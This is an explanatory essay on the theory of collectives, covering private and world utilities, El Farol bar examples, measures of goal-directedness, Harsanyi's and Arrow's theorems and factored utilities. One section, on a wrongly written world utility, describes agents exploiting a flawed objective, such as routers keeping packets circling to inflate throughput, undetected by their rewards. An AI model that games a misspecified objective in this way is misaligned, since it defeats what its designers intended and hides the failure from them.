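# Collectives: private utilities, world utility and the problem of designing one to serve the other

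## What is a collective, and what problem does its designer face?

A collective is a system of adaptive agents in which each agent acts as if to maximise a function of its own, and a further function rates how the system as a whole behaves. Examples include a human economy and a data network in which every router picks the next stop for the packets that pass through it. The subject borrows from game theory, economics and machine learning, but its central problem is an engineering one. The designer of a collective can often decide what each agent will try to achieve, and has to choose those goals so that the whole system does well.

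David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer posed the problem in this form at NASA's Ames Research Center. In a technical report, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), they surveyed more than a dozen neighbouring fields, concluded that none of them covered the problem, and proposed their own framework. They called such a system a COIN, short for "collective intelligence". In 2004 they edited a volume, *Collectives and the Design of Complex Systems*, which opens with a second survey, *A Survey of Collectives* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2004). In it they use the name "collective" and list ecosystems, economies and the organelles of a living cell as examples alongside the artificial systems.

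### The basic terms

An *agent* is anything that chooses among several actions and adjusts its later choices based on the result. It may be a person, a firm or a program. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The *joint move*, z, is the combination of all the agents' actions. If ten people each choose one of two evenings, a joint move is a list of ten choices, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists.

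What an agent gets out of an action in a collective usually depends on what the others do, so utilities are functions of the agents' joint move, z. Agent i's *private utility*, gᵢ(z), is the function that the agent acts as if to maximise. The *world utility*, G(z), is the function that a designer or outside observer uses to rate the system. Wolpert (2003), in *Collective Intelligence*, formally defines a collective using only these two kinds of function. Most collectives of practical interest are also large and scattered, with little central control. The 1999 report made those features part of the definition, but by 2003 Wolpert regarded them as common and inessential. In his example, the economy, the agents are people pursuing their personal rewards, and an observer might take gross domestic product, averaged over time, as G, even if none of those people care about it.

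A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint move at which no agent can raise its own utility by changing only its own move. In symbols, gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every action a open to it, where z₋ᵢ is the moves of all the other agents. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. The world utility G does not appear in the definition, so an equilibrium can be good or bad for the whole. Equilibrium is also only a rough forecast of behaviour. Tumer and Wolpert point out that large adaptive systems seldom operate at or near equilibrium, and that their agents are rarely fully rational.

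*Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and shifting towards actions that have brought higher rewards. In one of the simplest forms, the agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another in case the estimate is wrong. It doesn't need a teacher to show it the right answer or, in most versions, a model of its surroundings. In a collective, the rewards come from the agent's private utility, so whoever sets that utility strongly influences what the agent learns.

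### Satellites, rovers and packets

Several of the tasks behind the framework are the kind a space agency faces. A constellation of communication satellites has to relay as much information as it can, weighted by importance. A team of planetary rovers has to collect high-quality scientific data. On the ground, the routers in a communication network have to divide traffic so that total throughput is high. G is fairly easy to write down in all of these cases, but it is hard to work out from G what one satellite or router should do in the next second.

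Wolpert and Tumer describe three obstacles to having one computer work out every part's action and send out orders. The parts may be unable to communicate with the centre, as when signals between satellites take too long. The central processor may be too weak to work out a plan for the whole system. Or it may be powerful enough in principle, but nobody knows what algorithm it should run. Putting a single reinforcement learner in charge does not help, because it would have to search through the joint moves. A thousand routers with two outgoing links each have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint moves, a number with 302 digits.

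The standard engineering approach to this problem was to model the system in detail and then tune the interactions between its parts by hand until they cooperated. Wolpert and Tumer break the modelling approach into three steps. The engineer first writes down a model whose parameters, θ, set things such as the agents' utilities, their learning algorithms and the links between agents. The engineer then works out the function f that maps θ to the resulting behaviour, and finally searches for a θ that makes the expected world utility high.

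They object to every step. The model has to describe many learning algorithms running at once, in a noisy, changing environment, on hardware that fails. If it describes the failures slightly wrong, the finished design may be brittle. The function f rarely has an explicit solution unless the model is crudely simplified, and even when f is known, inverting it is often impossible. If the engineer swaps one learning algorithm for another, the whole analysis has to be redone. Training the agents in a simulation and then sending them the results avoids some of the central control, but it depends just as much on getting the details of the simulation right.

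These arguments are based on the nature of large systems, not on measurements, and their strength depends on the size of the system. Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge that a detailed model may be the better choice when designers can build one and have a fair degree of control over the environment.

For the remaining cases, Wolpert and Tumer propose letting the agents adapt. Each agent runs its own learning algorithm over its own small set of actions, which keeps each search manageable, and the designer concentrates on the private utilities. The designer has to know G but can remain largely ignorant of the dynamics. Wolpert and Tumer admit that, without a model of the system, the designer may be unable to prove that a given change will raise G and may have to rely on arguments that it plausibly should.

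### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The *forward problem* is to work out how a collective will behave, given its agents and their private utilities. The *inverse design problem* is to choose the private utilities, and anything else the designer can choose, so that G is high. Both problems can arise in the same system. An engineer who has yet to program a fleet of rovers faces the inverse problem, but once the rovers exist and nobody can alter them, the engineer faces the forward problem. In a working network, the forward problem might be to find the states that cause the worst congestion.

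Most sciences that study systems of many interacting parts have worked on the forward problem. Ecologists ask what population dynamics follow from given interactions between species, and game theorists ask how given players will play. Wolpert and Tumer think it is hopeless, in general, to try to solve the inverse problem by collecting forward results and looking up one that fits, because those results contain very little about how to produce the behaviour the designer wants unless it is close to one already studied. Wolpert and Tumer also suggest that work on the inverse problem might teach us something about natural collectives, as work on designing steam engines led to thermodynamics, though so far this is only an analogy.

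They gave most of their attention to private utilities, but the design parameters they list also include the learning algorithms and who communicates with whom. A designer can often also choose how many agents there are and what each one controls. A city that automates its traffic lights could put one agent in charge of each light, each junction or each district. Those would be three different collectives, even if G were the same in all of them, say average delay.

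Not every designer has all of these choices. In air traffic, the agents are pilots and controllers who already have their own aims, so the designer can only add incentives. Economists study such problems as mechanism design. When the agents are programs, the designer writes their aims from scratch. Sometimes the task does not specify G, and the designer has to construct it.

### The El Farol bar

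In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur published a puzzle that became the favourite test case of researchers in this field. Every week a group of people decide separately whether to go to a bar called El Farol, which is pleasant up to a certain attendance and unpleasant beyond it. Each person wants to go if the others leave enough room and stay home otherwise, so each has to predict the attendance before choosing.

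If most people expect a quiet night, they go and the bar is crowded. If most expect a crowd, they stay at home and the bar is empty, so either prediction proves wrong. Suppose there are a hundred people and room for sixty. If exactly sixty go, none of them has a reason to stay at home, and any of the other forty who joined them would make the bar overcrowded. Every way of picking the sixty therefore gives a Nash equilibrium, so Wolpert and Tumer's statement that the game has essentially none unless the players randomise is too strong if taken literally. But there is no equilibrium in which everybody reasons in the same way and so does the same thing. A person at home on the day cannot tell whether she is one of the sixty.

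Arthur was interested in how people reason when perfect foresight is impossible. Turning his puzzle into a design problem requires a world utility, G. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999), each agent picks one of seven nights to attend the bar in the following week. G is the sum of a reward for each night, which is low when the bar is nearly empty or packed. A later version, in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 2000), used 168 agents, four times the 42 needed to put six people in the bar every night. With that many agents, some nights must be overcrowded, so the design problem is to choose which nights those are.

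### Ten players and two nights

A version small enough to work by hand has the same feature. Ten players each choose one of two nights. If x players choose the same night, each gets an enjoyment of exp(−x/2), which falls by about 39 per cent with every extra person. Their total enjoyment is x·exp(−x/2), which is 0.607 for one player, peaks at 0.736 for two, and falls to 0.067 for all ten. G is the sum of these totals over the two nights.

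Suppose each player's private utility is her own enjoyment. For each way of splitting the ten, the table shows what the players get, what someone on the busier night would get by switching, and G.

| Split | Each player on the quieter night | Each player on the busier night | A busier-night player who switches | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | – | 0.007 | 0.607 | 0.067 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.607 | 0.011 | 0.368 | 0.707 |
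| 2 and 8 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.223 | 0.882 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.223 | 0.030 | 0.135 | 0.881 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.082 | 0.840 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.821 |

The best split is 2 and 8. The night with two people is about as good as a night can be, and the other is bad because it takes everyone else. G measures only total enjoyment, not whether the split is fair to the eight. The two on the quiet night are happy to stay where they are, but any one of the eight who switches raises her enjoyment from 0.018 to 0.223, about a twelvefold increase.

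When she switches, the seven players she leaves behind gain 0.083 between them because their night is less crowded. The two she joins drop from 0.368 to 0.223 each, and their joint loss of 0.289 slightly outweighs the combined gain of her and the seven, so G falls from 0.882 to 0.881. At 3 and 7, a player on the busier night still gains by moving, but this move lowers G to 0.840. One more move brings the split to 5 and 5 and G to 0.821. Nobody gains by moving after that, because a player who switched would go from 0.082 to 0.050. If we leave randomised play aside, the Nash equilibria are exactly the 252 joint moves that split the players evenly.

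So selfish play ends at a split that is worse than all the others except the two most lopsided. G would be higher on average, at 0.844, if each player tossed a coin to choose her night.

Self-interested moves can either raise or lower G here. When all ten players start on the same night, the first two to leave help themselves and raise G from 0.067 to 0.882. The third has just as clear a motive to leave, but her move lowers G. Her private utility includes the extra room she gets but not the harm to the people she joins. The same omission explains overused commons and Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey longer.

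Some of the designer's other options do affect this bar. With four players instead of ten, selfish play settles at 2 and 2, which is also the best split, so a designer who is allowed to turn people away can leave the private utilities alone. Changing what each agent controls helps somewhat. If two managers control five players each, and each maximises the total enjoyment of her own five, play settles at 4 and 6, with G at 0.840, because some of the crowding a manager causes affects her own players. A single manager of all ten would choose 2 and 8 immediately, but that is central control again, and it works only because this bar is tiny.

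Communication alone achieves little. The ten players could agree to split 2 and 8 and draw lots for the two good places, but each of the eight losers would still do better by breaking the agreement unless something bound her to it. Better learning would not help either, because players who are better at maximising their own enjoyment end up at 5 and 5 more reliably.

If the players are programs, though, the designer doesn't have to reward them with exp(−x/2). That private utility is natural for people on a night out but poor for G. The designer could reward each player's choice differently and leave the players as selfish as before. The problem is to decide what private utility each player should maximise.

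## Who decides what the agents and the whole are maximising?

An observer chooses a private utility to fit what each agent does and a world utility to rate the whole collective. Neither function has to exist inside the collective. Even when a designer writes a private utility into an agent's code, the agent's behaviour may not fit it, because a poor learning algorithm can be rewarded for one thing and end up doing another. Anyone can check an attributed private utility against the agent's behaviour, but the world utility can't be checked this way because it expresses what somebody wants from the system.

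### Judging agents by what they do

Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, builds his mathematics without any model of what goes on inside an agent. In this approach, which he calls behaviourist, the formulas use only certain broad features of an agent's behaviour. One reason he does this is that large systems are hard to model accurately. He also wants the same mathematics to cover both human economies and spin glasses, which are disordered magnets whose atoms push one another in conflicting directions.

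In their 1999 report, Wolpert and Tumer had already distinguished the utility in a program from the utility an analyst uses to describe the program's behaviour. Their theorems concern only the analyst's function, so they hold even if nobody can find a utility function in the agent's code, or if the agent has no code.

Wolpert and Tumer measure how well a move fits a given utility by its *intelligence*, which is the share of the agent's possible moves that would have done no better by that utility, with the other agents' moves held fixed. Suppose a player picks one of seven nights at the bar, and two of the other nights would have given her more enjoyment. The remaining five, including her own, would have done no better, so the intelligence of her move is 5/7, or about 0.71. At a Nash equilibrium, every agent's move has an intelligence of 1.

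The measure gives a lucky guess the same score as a careful calculation. Wolpert and Tumer accept this and its odd consequence that an incompetent agent may score higher on a utility unrelated to its program than on the one it is programmed to maximise.

### Worldviews and the first premise

An analyst can ask what information reaches an agent without looking inside it. Wolpert calls this information the agent's *worldview*, n. It consists of everything the agent uses to choose its move: past rewards, observations, orders from outside and any biases built in at the start. For a program that chooses nights at the bar, the worldview might be a record of its own rewards and its initial settings, but it need not include the formula used to calculate those rewards.

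The formal definition of an agent's worldview, n, has three conditions. First, any change in n must change the probability of at least one move. Second, once n is known, no other fact about the system may alter those probabilities, so P(x | n, w) = P(x | n) for a move x and any other variable w. Third, among the candidates that meet the first two conditions, n must be one that would let an ideal statistician choose as well as possible. The theory then needs no description of the agent's learning algorithm beyond the distribution P(x | n).

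Wolpert's *first premise* links the worldview to performance. Suppose a player has to choose between Monday and Tuesday, and Monday is in fact better. The table gives two worldviews she might have. In each, her enjoyment on either night takes one of two equally likely values, independently of the other night.

| Worldview | Monday | Tuesday | Monday's possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.1 or 0.3 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 |
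| Sharp | 0.3 or 0.4 | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |

Tuesday comes out ahead in one case out of four with the blurred worldview and never with the sharp one. Wolpert describes the difference with a curve he calls the *ambiguity*, which gives, for every number y, the probability that the better move's advantage is y or less. The sharp worldview's curve is never above the blurred one's and is sometimes below it. According to the first premise, if this is true for every pair of moves, the agent with the sharper worldview will choose better moves on average.

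The condition is strict, so the premise often doesn't settle the comparison. Doubling every reward in the blurred worldview would change Monday's possible advantages to −0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The average advantage would be larger, but so would Tuesday's lead in the one case where it wins, so the two curves cross. Wolpert draws a curve for which the premise supports neither scaling a private utility up nor scaling it down. In the sharp worldview, though, the premise would support doubling the rewards, because Monday never loses there and every possible advantage would grow.

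He needs two more premises before he can compare private utilities. One covers agents whose worldview does not specify their private utility. The other accounts for an agent collecting different data when it is trained on a different utility. Both matter mainly for learnability, which is how strongly a private utility depends on the agent's own move.

### Why some such premise is necessary

We have to assume that better information leads to better choices, obvious as it seems, because nobody can prove it for every learning algorithm. Wolpert had helped to show why. In 1996 he proved a *no-free-lunch theorem* for learning from examples, and in 1997 he and William Macready proved one for search. The theorems show that every algorithm does equally well on cases it has not yet seen if we average over all possible problems and give each the same weight.

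For example, if each of three nights is either good or bad, there are eight possible combinations. A player has tried Monday and Tuesday, found both good, and has to predict Wednesday. Two combinations fit what she has seen, one with a good Wednesday and one with a bad one. Whether she predicts that Wednesday will resemble the other nights or differ from them, she is right in one of the two. Predicting that it will resemble them is better only if nights tend to resemble one another, which is an assumption about the world.

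Suppose a learner looks at its records and always picks the night with the lower average reward. This works in some worlds, but it fails in ordinary ones, and it fails more reliably the more clearly the records separate good nights from bad ones. So no universal rule can connect the quality of an agent's information with the quality of its choices, and Wolpert has to assume a connection. He argues that his assumption is the most cautious one available because it involves only the likely values of the private utility and no feature of the algorithm. He thinks it should fail only when an algorithm suits its problem so badly that an adversary might have picked the problem to defeat it.

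That argument rests on plausibility, and it may be weaker for collectives than he allows. In the El Farol bar problem, a prediction that all the players share turns out wrong because they all act on it. The learners create this difficulty for one another, without an adversary choosing the problem.

### Does everything maximise something?

Any object behaves perfectly by a utility that equals 1 when the object does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. A stone at the bottom of a hill, for example, maximises the utility of lying there. Under Wolpert's measure, even a utility that is equal for all moves gives every move an intelligence of 1. If any behaviour maximises some utility, we seem to learn nothing about an agent from the claim that it maximises one.

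Wolpert and Tumer come close to accepting the conclusion. They speculate that one could view each particle in a physical system as perfectly maximising its own utility, given what the other particles do. The utility would be the particle's Lagrangian, the quantity from which physicists derive its motion. Many physical systems would then be games at a Nash equilibrium, and some spin glasses would be at an equilibrium that is worse for the particles than another possible arrangement.

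McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a version of the objection in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by its policy, meaning what it would do after every possible sequence of inputs. An observer imagines an environment for the system, including some event that counts as success. If no other policy would give a higher chance of at least one success, the observer may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that event to happen. They show that every system passes this test for some imagined environment, though the interpretation may be trivial, as it is when all policies would do equally well there.

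We could require the system's policy to be the only best one. That would exclude every system that behaves partly at random but admit every deterministic one, including the stone. We could also require the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as new inputs arrive. For systems without limits on memory or computation, this excludes nothing, because McGregor and colleagues prove that the observer can always update the beliefs by a close relative of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. They don't consider this abundance a defect, because they see agency as a perspective that an observer may choose to take, in more than one way.

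The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered the best-known reply to the objection. He held that we are justified in treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the *intentional stance*, when this helps us predict what the system will do. Few people could predict a chess program's next move from the state of its circuits, but anyone who assumes that it wants to win can narrow its likely moves to a few. The stone's made-up utility doesn't help us predict what the stone will do, because we have to know that before we can write the utility down.

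Researchers have since turned this idea into formal tests. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a system's internal dynamics instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings. Given a system and a POMDP, they check whether the system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about what is hidden, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and the goal. This test is more demanding than one based on behaviour alone, but it requires looking inside the system, which Wolpert wanted to avoid.

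MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, stay closer to Dennett and give a score in place of a yes or no. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each with probability one half. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To measure how far it is pursuing the cheese, they do the following:

1. They take a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
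2. For every level of success a mouse could have, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a family of models that range from always missing the cheese, through pure guessing, to always finding it.
3. They pick the model that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is the one that also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is −0.50.
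4. They subtract the same figure for pure guessing, which is log ½, or −0.69.

The mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, and no system can score above 0 for something it cannot affect.

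The score rules out the stone if the stone can do only one thing, because then there is nothing to predict. But a clockwork mouse that always turns left scores 0 for finding the cheese, which it does only half the time, the same as by guessing, and 0.69 for "being on the left". So triviality returns if the observer may choose any utility after seeing the behaviour. Preventing this requires a limit on which utilities count, and MacDermott and colleagues leave that limit to the observer, who can test one known utility or a whole class of them.

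Designers of artificial collectives have a more direct answer, because they choose the private utility before the agents act. If each of the ten players in the earlier bar example maximises her own enjoyment, they should settle at five on each night. A group that stayed at two on one night and eight on the other would show that they don't all do so. The designer can also change the reward and see whether the agents' behaviour changes with it. Changing a physical system's potential energy likewise changes what its particles "maximise", but the designer would have to express the goal through physical quantities that somebody can adjust, which Wolpert and Tumer regard as the hard part.

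The objection is more serious for natural collectives, where the observer usually sees the behaviour first and then fits a utility to it. That utility is informative only if it also predicts what the agents do in circumstances that were not used to fit it.

### Provided and constructed world utilities

Tumer and Wolpert distinguish two sources of G. A *provided* world utility comes with the task. For example, the operator of a data network wants high throughput, and the owners of a company may want its market value to rise. When the task supplies no world utility, the designer builds a *constructed* one from the agents' own utilities. It could be their sum, a combination of their sum and their variance, or the utility of the worst-off agent.

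These constructions can rank outcomes differently. Suppose three agents can end up with utilities of (9, 9, 1) or (6, 6, 6). The first outcome has the higher sum, 19 to 18, but the second has the higher minimum, 6 to 1. The agents' behaviour and preferences are the same in both calculations, so facts about the agents cannot settle whether to use the sum or the minimum.

In the ten-player bar, whether selfish play is a problem depends on the choice of G. With total enjoyment as G, the best split was two and eight, but selfish players settled at five and five. The worst-off player gets 0.082 at five and five and less at every other split, so if G is the worst-off player's enjoyment, selfish players reach the best split without a designer's help.

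Both constructions also require one agent's numbers to be comparable with another's. In standard decision theory, a person's utility function represents her preferences equally well if we multiply it by a positive constant or add a constant to it. If we multiply the third agent's utilities by 1.25, the totals become 19.25 and 19.5, so the second outcome now has the higher sum. If we multiply them by ten instead, the outcomes become (9, 9, 10) and (6, 6, 60), so the first now has the higher minimum. Neither change alters the third agent's preferences. One remedy is to rescale each person's utility so that her worst outcome counts as 0 and her best as 1, but that is a further decision about how much each person's gains count.

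### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

Two theorems limit how anyone can build one ranking from many. John Harsanyi proved one of them in 1955, for people who rank gambles as well as certain outcomes. Suppose each person's choices among gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, consistency conditions under which she acts as if she maximised the expected value of a utility. Suppose also that the group's ranking satisfies these axioms and agrees with the individuals whenever they are unanimous. Then the group's utility, G, must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

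A designer who maximises the expected minimum utility can overrule a preference that everyone shares. For example, two people might have a choice between a utility of 0.4 each for certain and a coin toss that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both prefer the toss, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. But the toss always leaves one of them with 0, so its expected minimum is 0, and the designer would choose the safe option, whose minimum is 0.4.

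Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and changing a person's weight has the same effect as changing the scale of her utility. So the designer still has to decide how to compare people's utilities. Not everyone accepts the premises, either. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that an equally weighted sum assigns the same value to giving one person a prize outright as to tossing a coin for it, although the toss seems fairer. Someone who shares that intuition has to give up one of the axioms for the group's ranking.

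Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem applies when the designer knows only how each agent ranks the outcomes, not how strongly it prefers one to another. Three agents might rank three outcomes differently, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No function G can represent these majorities, because G(A) would have to be greater than G(B), G(B) greater than G(C), and G(C) greater than G(A).

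Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more outcomes, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent overall ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two outcomes depends only on how the individuals rank those two.
- No single individual's preferences always decide the result.

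The sum and the minimum are exempt because they use more than rankings. This is easy to arrange for a collective of programs, since the designer wrote the agents' utilities and can declare them comparable. With people, the designer has to ask for their utilities, and they may have reasons to misreport them. Neither theorem restricts a provided world utility such as throughput, because it isn't built from the agents' preferences.

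### Economies, ecosystems and cells

Wolpert and Tumer say that a capitalist economy has no world utility of its own; an observer supplies one, such as gross domestic product. They use money to show how much depends on that choice. In a trade, one agent's account goes up as another's goes down, which links the agents' fortunes. For a given economy, this link will raise some world utilities and lower others, since if it raises G, it lowers −G. Whether money makes an economy work better therefore depends on the world utility used to judge it.

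The vocabulary of collectives gives an observer a way to judge an economy, but it adds little to economists' explanations of how one behaves. If each fisher on an overfished lake wants income, we can predict that they will take too many fish, and that a charge on each catch will make them take fewer. This explanation uses only private utilities, and economists had it long before anyone spoke of collectives. A world utility, such as the catch over the next fifty years, lets an observer call the overfishing a failure and compare remedies, but it had no part in causing the overfishing. Similarly, describing anti-trust law as a change to private utilities, as Wolpert and Tumer do, shows that legislators face the same kind of problem as designers of router networks. That may be useful, but it does not by itself predict what a given law will do.

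In an ecosystem, it is unclear even what the agents are, since they could be genes, individual organisms or species. Tumer and Wolpert list total biomass and the share of available free energy that the ecosystem exploits as possible world utilities. For a long space mission, they suggest the biodiversity that a given mass can sustain, which is a real design goal because somebody would have to choose the species. A wild forest has no such goal, so a low score on any of these measures would not be a failure.

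A living cell is a better candidate than a forest because natural selection acts on whole cells, and a cell whose parts work badly together leaves fewer descendants. Reproductive success has therefore helped to shape the cell's parts, so a biologist who treats it as the world utility can use it to explain why an organelle works as it does. No comparable process has selected forests for their biomass. This suggests, as a rough test, that a world utility can be used to explain a natural collective only if some process has favoured systems that score well on it. Otherwise it can only be used to rate them.

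Work on animal groups gives an example of a more informative account. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) compares groups with individuals by their resources: the information they sense, the states they can be in (including memory), the processes they can run and the actions open to them. One of its cases is a flock of pigeons flying home. If each bird's sense of direction has an independent error with variance σ², the average of n birds' directions has error variance σ²/n, so averaging over four birds halves the typical error. The birds compromise when their preferred directions differ a little, but follow a leader or split up when the directions differ a lot.

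An observer can measure these things and find the account wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues also derive predictions about when groups should switch from one way of deciding to another. They don't need an outside standard, because each bird is flying to get home. A pigeon also can't easily free-ride, since it contributes to the common direction just by flying with the flock. In such a case the private utilities and the rating of the whole nearly coincide, which a designer of artificial collectives has to arrange on purpose.

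### When the world utility is wrong

Suppose a designer succeeds completely in arranging it. Private utilities are *factored* if any change of one agent's move raises its private utility exactly when it raises G. Wolpert proves that this amounts to a condition on rankings. For any two moves a and b open to agent i, and any moves z₋ᵢ of the others,

sgn[gᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(b, z₋ᵢ)] = sgn[G(a, z₋ᵢ) − G(b, z₋ᵢ)],

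where sgn is +1, 0 or −1 according to whether the difference is positive, zero or negative. Each agent's private utility ranks its moves exactly as G does.

The G in this equation is the function the designer wrote down, which may not be what she wanted. If G ranks two of an agent's moves in the wrong order, the agent's private utility does too. Better learning makes this worse, because the agents find the wrongly favoured moves more reliably. Suppose an engineer wants packets to arrive but defines throughput as the number of packets that routers forward each second. A packet travelling in a circle then counts again at every step, and a perfectly factored design rewards the routers for keeping it there.

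Suppose the designer of the ten-player bar cares about the worst-off player but writes down total enjoyment as the world utility, perhaps because it is the usual choice. With factored private utilities, the players settle into a split of two and eight, and each of the eight gets 0.018. If the players had pursued their own enjoyment, everyone would have got 0.082. The designer has correctly solved the problem she wrote down, but the result is worse by her own standard.

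Multiplying G by a positive constant or adding a term that no agent can affect does no harm, because every ranking of joint moves stays the same. Small errors do limited harm. If the written G differs from the intended G by at most ε at every joint move, the joint move that maximises the written G falls short of the best possible value of the intended G by at most 2ε. Large errors are dangerous when they occur at joint moves that nobody thought about. In a large collective, a designer can check only a tiny fraction of the joint moves. If the written G is far too high at an unchecked one, competent agents may well end up there, and neither their rewards nor the recorded value of G will show that anything is wrong.

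## What must private utilities be like for the whole to do well?

A designer who has the right world utility, G, can still choose the wrong private utilities in two ways. A private utility may reward moves that lower G, as a player's own enjoyment does in the ten-player bar once two people have left the crowded night. Or it may rise and fall with G whenever the agent changes its move, but depend so heavily on what everyone else does that the agent can't tell which of its own moves helped. Wolpert and Tumer measure the two faults separately, and correcting one often makes the other worse.

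### Scoring a move twice

Both measures start from the intelligence of a move. If agent i has m possible moves, the intelligence of its move by a utility U is

εᵢ,U(z) = (number of moves a with U(a, z₋ᵢ) ≤ U(z)) / m.

Wolpert also lets the designer weight some moves more than others, and replaces the count with an integral when the moves form a continuous range. U can be any utility, so an analyst can score the same move by both the agent's private utility and G.

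In the following table, an agent has five moves and the other agents' moves stay the same. The columns give G and two candidate private utilities, g and h, with the intelligence of each move in brackets.

| Move | G | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 (0.2) | 0 (0.2) | 3 (0.6) |
| b | 12 (0.6) | 1 (0.6) | 1 (0.2) |
| c | 12 (0.6) | 1 (0.6) | 2 (0.4) |
| d | 15 (0.8) | 5 (0.8) | 5 (1.0) |
| e | 40 (1.0) | 6 (1.0) | 4 (0.8) |

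Move e is worth 25 more than d under G and only 1 more under g, but the scores in the two columns are identical because intelligence depends only on the order of the moves. This lets us compare utilities with different units, but a small loss and a large one can get the same score. An agent that maximises h picks d, which scores 0.8 by G even though it gives up 25 of the 30 units between the best move and the worst.

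An agent can also score fairly high without skill. If it picks at random among five moves of different value, it averages 0.6, and with two moves it averages 0.75. The average falls towards 0.5 as the number of moves grows.

### The central equation

Let s be the design, meaning everything the designer can set, including the private utilities. Nobody can predict exactly how a large collective will behave, so a design gives only a probability distribution over the values of G, written P(G | s). Let ε_g be the list of all the agents' scores by their private utilities, and ε_G the list of scores for the same moves by G. Wolpert's central equation is

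P(G | s) = ∫dε_G P(G | ε_G, s) ∫dε_g P(ε_G | ε_g, s) P(ε_g | s).

The integrals add up the contributions from all possible lists of scores. The three factors are easiest to read from right to left:

- P(ε_g | s) is the probability that the agents' moves earn a given list of private scores. The designer wants scores near 1 to be likely, which means that the agents can find good moves.
- P(ε_G | ε_g, s) connects the private scores to the scores by G. The designer wants the two lists to be equal, so that a move that is good for the agent is good for the whole.
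- P(G | ε_G, s) connects the scores by G to the value of G. The designer wants moves that are individually good by G to add up to a high G.

Selfish play in the ten-player bar settles at five and five, where every player's private score is 1. But if any one player switched, G would rise from 0.821 to 0.840, so every player's score by G is only 0.5. The players have learned as well as anyone could, so the failure lies entirely in the link between private utility and G.

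If each player's private utility is G itself, this link is perfect. Everyone then scores 1 at the splits of two and eight, which are also the best, and at no other joint move. It is still uncertain whether the players can learn to reach these splits, because they beat a split of three and seven by only 0.0015.

Wolpert presents the equation as a bridge between three fields. Machine learning deals with whether agents find good moves, economics and game theory with whether private and common interests agree, and search methods such as simulated annealing with whether individually good moves add up to a high G. Even if every agent scores 1 by G, the collective may be stuck on a poor peak that it can leave only if several agents move together. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse joint move to escape such a peak.

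The equation follows from the rules of probability, so no experiment could refute it. It would still hold if ε_g and ε_G stood for any other two quantities. It helps a designer identify which part of a design has failed, but predictions require further assumptions about the three factors.

### Factored utilities

An agent's context is the moves of all the other agents. Wolpert calls a private utility factored in a context if it gives each of the agent's moves the same intelligence as G does. In the table, g is factored but h is not. If every agent's private utility is factored in every context, ε_G always equals ε_g.

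The ranking condition already given, that a factored utility puts an agent's moves in the same order as G, is then his first theorem. Its proof needs two facts about intelligence:

1. A move's score depends only on how the utility orders the moves. Two utilities that order them alike therefore give the same scores.
2. A better move always has a higher score. If a is better than b, every move that is no better than b is also no better than a, and a's count includes a itself, which b's does not.

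Suppose g and G give every move the same score. If g ranks a above b, then a has the higher score under g and therefore under G, so G also ranks a above b. The same reasoning covers ties and the case where g ranks a below b, so the two orders agree. Conversely, if the orders agree, the scores are equal by the first fact.

The second theorem is that a private utility is factored in a context exactly when there is a strictly increasing function Φ such that gᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) = Φ(G(a, z₋ᵢ)) for every move a. In the table, Φ maps 10 to 0, 12 to 1, 15 to 5 and 40 to 6.

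If g is a strictly increasing function of G, both rank the moves in the same order, so g is factored by the first theorem. Conversely, suppose g is factored. Moves with the same G also have the same g, so each value of G in this context corresponds to exactly one value of g. Let Φ map each value of G to that value of g. Since a higher G always goes with a higher g, Φ is strictly increasing.

Φ may be different in every context, so designers can subtract from G any quantity that depends only on the other agents' moves, and the result is still factored. An agent's private utility may then fall while G rises, as long as the other agents caused the change. Wolpert and Tumer's Wonderful Life Utility and Aristocrat Utility both have this form.

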